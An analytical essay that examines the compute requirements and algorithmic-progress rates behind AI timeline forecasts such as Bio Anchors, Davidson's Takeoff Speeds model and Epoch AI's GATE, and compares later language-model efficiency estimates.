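Here C is the base-10 logarithm of effective training compute, measured at full automation, at 20% automation and at the start of the simulation. Epoch AI notes that several sources, including Davidson, expect substantial automation to become possible within a decade, and that a decade at current trends adds about five orders of magnitude. A decade of that growth from 5e25 FLOP puts 20% automation at about 1e30.5 FLOP. This is six orders of magnitude below the 1e36.5 FLOP required for full automation. Dividing six by the nearly eleven orders of magnitude between the start and full automation gives the default fraction of 0.55.

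Because the default is a fraction, changing the requirement changes the gap. With a fraction of 0.55, the gap is four orders of magnitude at the bottom of the permitted range, 1e33, and more than eight at the top. A user who lowers the requirement also gets a shorter period of partial automation, even if they didn't intend to change it.

### A software ceiling with both ends in Bio Anchors

One of the three arguments for *GATE*'s limit on software efficiency compares Davidson's 1e36 FLOP with the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Epoch AI credits the first number to Davidson and the second to Cotra, but the two sources are not independent. Davidson's number comes from shifting Cotra's distribution up by one order of magnitude, and the lifetime total is the starting point of one of her anchors.

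Almost all of the twelve orders of magnitude between them come from Cotra's assumptions. The lifetime total is 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds. Her medium-horizon network runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and trains for about 3e18 seconds. One order of magnitude comes from her adjustment for unsophisticated architectures, and nine and a half come from the extra experience she assumes AI will need. Another half an order separates the medium-horizon median from the combined one, and the last order comes from Davidson's allowance for AGI. If Cotra had relied on the lifetime anchor alone, the same comparison would have given three or four orders of magnitude.

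The other two arguments for *GATE*'s limit don't use Bio Anchors. Epoch AI estimates that an image classifier could in theory learn its task with about 1e11 FLOP, while one of the best existing ones took 4e21, which leaves room for ten orders of magnitude of improvement. It also estimates that algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude between 2014 and the time of writing, and thinks they will more likely than not improve by four more. The default limit is close to the figure from this last, more modest argument. It is 1e4 in the table of parameters but 1e5 in the accompanying text.

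That tenfold discrepancy matters because the limit determines how much of the requirement hardware has to meet. With a limit of 1e4, software can cover only four of the nearly eleven orders of magnitude between the starting point and 1e36.5. The largest training run would then have to reach about 3e32 physical FLOP, unless developers made up some of the difference by letting the AI compute for longer when it runs, as *GATE* allows. With a limit of 1e5, the run would have to reach only about 3e31.

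Because Bio Anchors is used twice, an error in it can affect a forecast in two opposing ways. If Cotra overestimated the data requirement by a factor of a thousand, for example, Davidson's figure would fall to 1e33, and the gap between it and the compute used in a human lifetime would shrink from twelve orders of magnitude to nine. The lower requirement would bring AGI closer, but the smaller gap would weaken an argument for large software gains, and smaller gains would push AGI further away. Someone who corrected only one of the two inputs would miss one of these effects.

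### What happens when users replace the number

Davidson reran his simulation with a median requirement of about 1e31 instead of 1e36. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. In his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he calls his usual median "pretty large" and says that with 1e31 he would put about 70% on a takeoff of less than three years, compared with roughly even odds with 1e36.

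Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, used a still lower median of 3e29 FLOP in the Bio Anchors framework when he wrote a story about the next five years of AI. He later suggested that readers enter the same value in Davidson's model. He also proposed, as optional changes, narrowing the FLOP gap from four orders of magnitude to two and doubling the returns to software research.

Kokotajlo's requirement of 3e29 FLOP is six orders of magnitude more than the 3e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. At the old growth estimate of 3.6-fold a year, the largest training run would reach it in early 2031. At the new estimate of 10.7-fold, it would have done so in early 2026. So unless the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI, either 3e29 is too low or effective compute hasn't grown that fast. Kokotajlo's number seemed aggressive but workable with the old growth estimate, and is much harder to defend with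 the new one.

A user can also infer the requirement from what AI can already do. If systems trained with 1e28 effective FLOP could readily automate 20% of research tasks, Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would put the requirement at 1e32. This method does not start from the brain or evolution, but its accuracy depends on the measurement of the 20% and the guess about the gap.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, goes furthest in replacing the biology. It starts from scaling laws, which are equations fitted to how a language model's error in predicting text falls with more training compute. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The excess above that minimum determines how long a passage a model can write before an ideal judge could tell it from a person's. Halving the excess roughly doubles the amount of text the judge needs. A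 forecaster chooses a length, such as that of a scientific paper, works out how small the excess must be, and uses the scaling law to find the training compute. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound. A model that could imitate a scientist's papers that well could presumably do the scientist's thinking, but a model might also do the thinking without imitating so well.

The Direct Approach does not use the brain's FLOP/s, the parameter estimate or the weights on the anchors. Someone must still choose the length of the text, which plays much the same role as Cotra's horizon. The method also assumes that a scaling law fitted to existing models will hold for far larger ones. Like Bio Anchors, it needs forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to produce a date. If the two methods agreed on the compute requirement, that would be fairly independent evidence about it, but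 agreement on the date would be weaker evidence because both could use the same wrong growth rate.

### Objections to the biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, thinks the method is mistaken. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, a change that no steady rate of improvement in an earlier technology would have described. On this view, the computation that a brain or evolution used is no guide to what a developer will need, because the developer will be using a different method.

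The spread of the anchors lends this some support. The lifetime and evolution anchors both describe how human intelligence came about, yet their medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. With medians that far apart, the final estimate depends mostly on the weights given to the anchors, which are judgments about machine learning more than about biology.

Even the evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit. Cotra counts only the computation done by animals' nervous systems, but *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution also needed an environment. Simulating one rich enough to select for intelligence could take far more compute than storing text for a language model. Cotra defends the limit partly by pointing to AlphaStar, whose entire training took less compute, by her estimate, than one second of evolution. If AI training were no more efficient than natural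 selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. This is a good reason to think developers can beat evolution at some tasks, but it leaves open how much compute it would take to simulate a suitable environment for the abilities that took evolution longest.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander replies to the critics that the strange anchors hardly matter. He argues that the highest and lowest ones cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He is right about the median. That medium-horizon anchor alone gives 3e34 and the full mixture gives 1e35, a difference of less than a year at 3.6-fold annual growth.

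I don't think this answers Yudkowsky, though.

The remaining anchor is also a comparison with the brain, so anyone who considers such comparisons uninformative has no reason to accept it. The cancellation also holds only for the median. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors account for much of the probability of early dates, and dropping them would make the forecast look more certain without any new evidence.

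The choice between horizons matters more than Alexander suggests, even over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. The short and long horizons are seven orders apart, a gap that takes more than twelve years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and almost seven at 10.7-fold. Davidson's rerun with 1e31 moved his median by about a decade.

So far, only the lifetime anchor, which has the lowest compute estimate, has been tested. As of the start of 2025, the largest training run had used 5e25 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 1.2e28 FLOP, slightly more than the anchor's median. Transformative AI didn't follow, which counts against the anchor, though Cotra had already given it a weight of only 5%.

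Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, and a trained model may handle much longer tasks. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, and Alexander reports that they are now progressing through tasks that take people hours. If anything, that favours the short-horizon anchor, although developers also train these models on longer tasks. At 10.7-fold growth, the largest training run will reach that anchor's median of 1e31 in the second half of 2027.

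## The algorithmic-progress estimate taken from image classifiers

How soon a training run reaches any of these requirements depends on how quickly algorithms improve. In 2020 hardly anyone had measured this for neural networks. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI study of image classifiers, was the main attempt. Cotra based her rate of improvement mostly on its result, then lowered it. Davidson took his rate from hers. Later measured rates were much higher than either, so both forecasts were too late partly for the same reason.

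### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Machine learning researchers usually report progress as higher benchmark scores and ignore how much computation they took. Hernandez and Brown held the score fixed and measured how much less training compute each new design needed to reach it. They chose the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time.

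For each later network, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the FLOP per image, the number of images in the training set, and the number of passes through that set before the network matched AlexNet. They tried a dozen or so designs, mostly with public code, and six of them (counting AlexNet) held the efficiency record at some point. The second, GoogLeNet, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. The last, EfficientNet-b0 in 2019, needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes and used half the FLOP on each. The required compute therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years. Chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have gained only 11-fold in efficiency over the same period.

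The exact figure depends on some technical choices. AlexNet gained just 0.3 percentage points of accuracy in the last third of its training. If it had stopped before that, the saving would have been 30-fold, which lowers the yearly rate only from 1.7-fold to 1.6-fold. A bigger choice was how to lower the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step of training. Lowering it smoothly instead of in sudden drops often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Dividing the 44-fold saving by four would leave a yearly rate of 1.4-fold.

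Even so, Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress. AlexNet reached a score no earlier system had, and enlarging an older system to match it would have taken far more compute. Their measurement starts after that jump and so leaves it out. They suggested that such breakthroughs could be worth another factor of 100 or more. Multiplying the 44 by 100 would give 3.3-fold progress a year, but the 100 rests on a rough argument and nobody measured it.

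They also collected a few results from other tasks:

| Task | Saving in compute | Period | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labelling at AlexNet's level | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Image labelling at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger network | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months | 1.6-fold |
| Translation, from Seq2Seq to the Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months | 4-fold |
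| Translation, from GNMT to the Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months | 9-fold |
| The board game Go, from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months | 8-fold |

The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models, so the translation results were closer to what developers went on to scale up. A forecaster in 2020 still had a decent reason to prefer the image figure, which covered seven years and several record holders. Both translation results measure the gain from one new design, and the Go result came from a single research group.

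Hernandez and Brown themselves used the image figure to make a broader estimate. Between 2012 and 2018, training compute for the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and image labelling became 25 times more efficient. They multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this step more speculative than the rest of their work because the largest experiments involved games and language, for which they thought 25 was probably too low.

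### Cotra's slower rates

Cotra used the same figure but adjusted it in the opposite direction. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she writes, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and says she spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. One, which Hernandez and Brown reproduced, was a trend in software for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem common in industry. In a test designed by the head of a company that sells such software, the time needed to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months over 21 years. The other was Katja Grace's 2013 study of algorithmic progress in six fields. Cotra didn't examine it in detail because it mostly predates modern neural networks, but Paul Christiano told her its results were consistent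 with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra gave two reasons to expect slower progress towards a transformative model than on these narrow benchmarks. First, large groups of researchers had worked directly on the benchmarks, but nobody can work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model before one exists, so improvements would have to carry over from work on other systems. Second, a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before the total computation needed to train it halved. She expected many readers to change her assumptions, and some to adjust towards faster progress.

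The first reason is weaker if the systems that researchers are already improving, such as language models, develop into the transformative ones, because little would then have to carry over to a different kind of system. The translation results were also a reason against choosing a slower rate, because they suggested that the image figure might already be too low for language.

Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every two years for the others. She also limited how far it could fall below its 2020 level, with limits ranging from two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to five for the evolution anchor. With her weights on the anchors, the average halving time is about 2.3 years, close to the 2.5 years in Davidson's model.

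### How much of the error came from the source

For language models, required compute has halved roughly every eight months, according to MIT CSAIL, which is nearly 3-fold a year. Counting in doublings of efficiency per year makes it possible to divide up the error:

| Estimate | Halving time | Gain per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, as a single figure | 2.5 years | 1.3-fold | 0.40 |
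| Image labelling | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 0.75 |
| Later language-model figure | 7 to 8 months | 3-fold | 1.58 |

The shortfall is 1.18 doublings a year. About 70% of it was already in the image-classifier estimate, and Cotra's adjustment to that estimate added the remaining 30%.

At least one other forecast starts from the same measurement. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* extends the 16-month halving to the end of the decade, for a gain of about 160-fold, and gives 100- to 1,000-fold as a reasonable range. Over ten years, a halving every 2.5 years gives 16-fold, and the later estimate of a 3-fold yearly gain gives about 59,000-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but both are far below 59,000-fold because they share the earlier measurement.

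The 3-fold rate could itself be wrong. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing level of performance. If that were right, almost all of the error would have come from the source.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander explains the low image figure by the difficulty of the task. He argues that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while progress at the frontier of AI still had a long way to go. The comparison between images and translation fits this explanation, but the comparison within image labelling doesn't. ResNet-50's level was considerably harder to reach than AlexNet's (92.9% instead of 79.1%), yet the halving time was almost the same, which surprised Hernandez and Brown. The kind of task may therefore have mattered more than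 its difficulty, in which case Cotra wouldn't have seen the problem by using a harder image benchmark.

### The rate in Davidson's model

Davidson reports that most measurements in specific fields show algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. He uses a doubling time of 2.5 years, taken from Bio Anchors, and calls it conservative. He estimates that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and also shorten takeoff.

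Elsewhere in the same summary, he argues that superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, partly because software is "already doubling roughly once per year". The two figures are consistent only if algorithms for training AGI improve much more slowly than algorithms in general, as Cotra argues. So his model includes her judgment as well as the measurement behind it, and the two forecasts agree on algorithmic progress because both use her adjustment.

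"Conservative" is also an awkward word for this choice. Assuming a slow rate lowers the risk of predicting AGI too early, but someone who needs time to prepare for AGI would be safer assuming a fast one.

### Re-running the Takeoff Speeds model

In 2025 John Crox put newer data into the Takeoff Speeds model. With its original settings, the interactive version has AI capable of automating the whole economy in about 2040. (Davidson's median of 2043 comes from the Monte Carlo simulation.)

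Crox first changed the growth rates. In Epoch AI's data, the physical compute used for training grew 4- to 5-fold each year and algorithms became about 3 times more efficient each year. Together these make roughly 12-fold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the original settings. Crox kept the model's assumption about how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, and reached the 3-fold rate by making research effort grow faster.

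His other change was to lower the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, a figure he inferred from a guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate.

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth figures only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The effects overlap, so their sizes depend on which change comes first. Faster growth brings the date forward by about five years if it comes first, but by only about three once the requirement is lower. The lower requirement brings the date forward by eight years if it comes first and six if it comes second. It has the larger effect in either order, but it has weaker support, because Epoch AI's growth figures come from records of training runs, while the new requirement depends on Crox's estimate that AI could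 automate 2.5% of research tasks.

Crox's overall date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which he worked out mostly in spreadsheets. In the central scenario, growth in compute and algorithms gradually slows, and full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. It arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario and in 2035 in the conservative one. The conservative scenario assumes that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, because some critics think Epoch AI's method overstates progress.

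### Two versions of the old growth rate

Alexander says in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's model. Both figures include assumed algorithmic progress of around 1.3-fold a year, so they differ almost entirely in the growth of physical compute, which is about 2.8-fold a year in Alexander's figure and 2-fold in Crox's.

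Alexander multiplies separate yearly estimates for spending and for the price of computation. Crox's figure describes the early years of the interactive model, before AI is useful enough for investors to raise spending sharply. In those years, the share of chip capacity used for training grows 55% a year, the share of the world economy spent on computation grows 19%, and the economy grows 3%. These rates combine to give 1.9-fold growth a year. Chips improve very slowly in the simulation.

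The training share stops rising when it reaches a cap of 10%, and with the original settings, physical compute then grows only about 25% a year from around 2029. But once AI can do enough useful work to attract much more money, Davidson expects effective compute to grow about 5-fold a year for a while, then about 2.5-fold. Because the growth rate changes this much, 3.6-fold is best read as a rough average.

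The baseline affects how much of the gap between actual and expected growth is attributed to algorithmic progress. Measured in logarithms, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap if growth was 10.7-fold and the forecasters expected 3.6-fold, but just over half if growth was 12-fold and they expected 2.5-fold.

### Whether one correction would have been enough

Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone in Bio Anchors "would have gotten it very close". The simple formula supports this conclusion. With a requirement of 1e36 FLOP and 3.6-fold annual growth, it puts AGI around the end of 2042. Raising only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, moves the date to the second half of 2033. Correcting spending and chip prices as well moves it only to early 2032.

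Cotra's own model is more complicated because it limits algorithmic progress. The requirement for her medium-horizon network can fall by at most three orders of magnitude. If it halves every two years, it reaches that limit by 2040, about a decade before the model's median date. If it falls 3-fold a year, it reaches the limit in 2026. If progress then stops, the requirement in 2050 is 3e31 FLOP in both cases. Correcting the rate would raise the chance of early dates, since the requirement in 2030 would be 1,000 times lower than in 2020 instead of 32 times lower. It would change the median much less unless the limits also changed.

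Alexander doesn't mention Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress, but the later data give good reason to raise them. Six years of 3-fold annual progress make a gain of about 730-fold. That is already more than the two orders of magnitude she allowed for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and close to the three she allowed for the medium-horizon one. Her model therefore needed higher limits as well as a faster halving time.

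The re-run of Davidson's model is less favourable to Alexander's claim. Correcting all the growth rates, including physical compute, brings full automation forward five years, to late 2034. Algorithms make up a little over half of that correction, so by a rough proportional estimate, correcting them alone would bring it forward three years, to around 2037. That shift is within the two to five years Davidson expected from a faster rate. The 2037 date is well after 2030 but within the range Alexander describes as current, from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so whether it counts as "very close" depends on the standard.

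Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. He leaves out the lower requirement, which moved the date more than the new growth figures did. This matters to his argument because he also thinks Cotra's anchors were about right, and Crox's 2e32 is 5,000 times lower than the requirement Davidson derived from those anchors. The 2030 result doesn't support the anchors, because the calculation replaced them.

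### Inputs without a range

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a post by Marius Hobbhahn, shows how much changing the inputs to Cotra's model, but not its method, could change the forecast. He modified her code and at first treated one set of results as his aggressive case. After further thought he adopted it as his main view, with a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI. He warned that he might have misunderstood the report or changed the code incorrectly.

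Hobbhahn's criticism of single fixed values applies especially to algorithmic progress. Cotra spread the training requirement over many orders of magnitude but gave each anchor one halving time, even though she had researched this input least. The image and translation results alone ranged from 1.6-fold to about 9-fold a year. In the simple formula, raising algorithmic progress from only 1.3-fold to 4-fold a year moves AGI from 2042 to 2032. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the current median date. A range for algorithmic progress would have raised that chance, provided the limits also had a range.

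Cotra published tools that let people change the inputs, and some forecasters supplied their own. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a tournament on existential risks in which superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, answered questions related to Cotra's model. Their predictions differed substantially from hers on algorithmic efficiency, hardware costs and willingness to spend. The tournament had no forecasts of the training requirement, so the dates calculated from its predictions still used Cotra's estimate.

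The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a more general objection. He argued that all the work on anchors hid a simple assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even the requirement based on evolution eventually becomes affordable. His secondary example was algorithmic progress, for which the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

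The re-run supports this, and the second number there is the training requirement. Changing the requirement and the growth rates in Davidson's model was enough to bring full automation forward by more than a decade, with the rest of the simulation largely unchanged.

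## The algorithmic-progress estimate taken from language models

The 3-fold yearly gain that made Cotra's and Davidson's rates look slow comes largely from one study. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI and others at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, so the eight-month figure that CSAIL publishes is the same estimate.

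Hernandez and Brown had retrained old networks and counted the FLOP. Ho and colleagues worked mostly from published results, so they had far more models but had to infer the reduction in compute statistically.

### A scaling law with a date in it

The researchers collected more than 400 language models tested on passages from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 had all the information the analysis needed: a test score, a publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The score, called loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. To stop any one paper from counting too heavily, they used at most three models from each.

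They started from a scaling law published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues then let parameters and data become more valuable each year:

N_eff = N × e^(n × years) and D_eff = D × e^(d × years)

A model from 2023 thus behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it has, and the rates n and d determine how much more. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of n and d. For example, if effective parameters doubled every two years and effective data doubled every year, effective compute would double every eight months.

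Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The main difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved together. Early models are small and use old methods, while recent ones are mostly large and use new methods, so the equation can fit much of the improvement as an effect of either size or date. Separating the two would take models that nobody had a reason to train, such as a 2014 design trained with 2023 levels of compute. The study's total gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 is therefore an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues point out that they never observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the overlap could cut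 the total about tenfold. That would lower the average yearly gain over the nine years from 3-fold to about 2.4-fold.

The estimate also combines gains from better algorithms with gains from better training text. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later training that improves how well a model follows instructions or reasons.

### The interval that grew

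When Ho and colleagues published the study at the NeurIPS conference, their preferred version of the equation gave 6.1 months instead of 8.4. Pooling the different versions gave 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract kept the headline estimate of about eight months but widened the interval to 2 to 22 months. (The abstract calls this a 90% interval, while the main text gives nearly the same range as a 95% interval.) Epoch AI's web summary of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, still gave the old interval of 5 to 14 months in May 2026.

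The headline estimate did not change, so a forecaster who checked only that figure would have missed the wider interval. As yearly gains, the old interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold and the new one from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest values, but the range is much wider even without them.

### What forecasters took from it

Epoch AI's own model, *GATE*, uses the estimate in more than one form. Its introduction to effective compute gives halving times of "9 to 16 months" and cites three studies, but the headline figure from one of them, Ho and colleagues, falls outside that range. Its argument for a limit on software efficiency uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In the model itself, software progress starts at a continuous growth rate of 70% a year.

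| Version of the estimate | Equivalent halving time | Gain per year | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline of Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 33,000-fold |
| *GATE*, argument for the software limit | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| *GATE*, starting rate | 12 months | 2-fold | 1,100-fold |

The differences look small over one year, but over ten they amount to a factor of thirty. *GATE* uses a faster rate to argue for how far software can improve and a slower one to set how quickly it gets there, so the differences also affect its results in different directions. The entry for the starting rate gives no source for the 70%. Twelve months is the midpoint of 9 and 16 on a logarithmic scale, which may explain the figure.

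The 0.4 matches the nine-month halving that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reported for image classifiers in 2022. *GATE* cites their study alongside the language-model study as though the two supported each other. They do to some extent, since they cover different models and tasks. But Erdil and Besiroglu also co-wrote the language-model study, which used their method of fitting a scaling law that includes a date. If that method counts gains from scale as algorithmic progress, both estimates are too high.

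John Crox used a 3-fold rate in his update of the Takeoff Speeds model, and Scott Alexander used the same rate to judge Bio Anchors. Both took it from Epoch AI as a single value, so neither the old interval nor the new one affected their results.

The timelines model published with AI 2027 in April 2025 depends on algorithmic progress in another way. Its simulation gives equal weight to the rates of algorithmic progress and compute growth, and help from AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. The equal weighting is close to what Ho and colleagues' estimate implies. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms add 3-fold, algorithms supply 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If algorithms added 1.5-fold, they would supply only 22%, and help from AI would speed up a much smaller share of the growth. Someone who reran the code without the speed-up got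 a median of March 2031 for a superhuman coder, instead of roughly the start of 2029.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced it, also measures progress in effective compute, so the question of how much past growth came from software applies to it too.

### Gains that depend on scale

The most direct challenge came from an MIT paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Neil Thompson co-wrote both this paper and the original study. The researchers trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a total saving of 21.7-fold compared with an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers commonly used before the Transformer. When the researchers combined the changes in one model, the saving was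 only 7.9-fold.

That is far below 22,000. To account for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The advantage was 29-fold at the better of two performance levels they compared, and they extrapolated it to about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets.

The compute saving from switching from an LSTM to a Transformer changes with scale when the two have different scaling exponents. If an LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is training compute, and a Transformer's falls faster, as C^(−b), the saving grows as C^(b/a − 1). When a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. Forecasters assume this when they multiply physical compute by a single efficiency factor.

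*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then keep increasing compute without improving their algorithms further. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM were ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, Ho and colleagues' method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain, or about 1.4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* therefore calls the eight-month figure mostly an artefact of the method.

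Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

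For a forecaster, the choice of baseline may matter more than the total gain. Developers had already adopted the Transformer by 2020, the base year for Cotra's requirement, so its advantage over an LSTM can't lower her requirement or *GATE*'s. Without that advantage, the 3,360-fold gain shrinks to 9.5-fold over about six years, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and better ways of splitting text into units because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. Including the highest of those estimates would raise the rate to about 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach's later article, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

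These results are themselves limited because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards. The 352-fold figure therefore depends on extending a fitted curve over many orders of magnitude. The 3,360-fold total also falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5.

The original method also has a reasonable defence. The dataset contains Transformers of different sizes from several years. If the later ones were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the equation should show no progress among them. In principle, this comparison separates the effect of better algorithms from that of larger scale, but the data may be too noisy for it to work. When Ho and colleagues left out the Transformers, which removed about half the models, the interval became wide enough to include zero progress. They had also warned that their extrapolation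 ignored gains that depend on scale.

Anson Ho, the first author, discussed the subject in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter. One critic says Ho has minor objections to the work of Gundlach and colleagues but accepts their main point, including what it implies about his own method. If so, the dispute is now less about whether scale matters than about how much of the old estimate forecasters can still use.

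### Faster estimates from newer models

Other recent estimates are higher than 3-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then described each model with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods. Within a family, compute varies while the algorithms don't, which avoids the main problem of the 2024 study. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),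 or about 6, each year.

The range is 1-fold to 50-fold, and most of that uncertainty comes from k. The first two LLaMA families give central estimates of 5-fold and 4-fold, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the 20-fold figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the headline estimate would be between 4-fold and 5-fold. They assume that a year's gain is the same at every scale, since they lacked the data to test this.

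The researchers describe their result as broadly consistent with earlier work and treat that consistency as a reason to trust the new method. The new estimate is therefore not strong confirmation of the old one, because a very different result would have given them more reason to doubt the method.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got a much higher rate by measuring how quickly developers catch up with a capability level that someone has already reached. For each level, the researcher tracked the record for the least training compute used to reach it, and fitted a line through the records from 2023 to 2025. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from later stages of training as well as pre-training.

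Some of this saving comes from compute that the calculation leaves out. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), and the calculation doesn't count the compute used for the larger model. Reasoning models can reach a given score with less training compute because they use more compute when they run. Newer models may also score better partly because developers prepared them for the tests. On the other hand, the analysis omits many proprietary models because their training compute isn't publicly known, which could make the estimated rate too low.

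### Different questions and real disagreements

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, counting from early Transformers | 1.5-fold | Changes to network design and training methods, 2017 to 2023 |
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Progress with data and model size fixed |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | Pre-training, including better data, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Test performance, including later training |
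| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold (3 to 40) | The same, for models with the highest algorithmic quality |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023 to 2025 |

The highest and lowest estimates in the table can both be right. A small company copying last year's best model benefits from distillation, while the first developer to reach a new level has no better model to copy. The catch-up rate is therefore the wrong input for predicting when AGI first arrives, though it would be a better guide to how soon other developers could follow.

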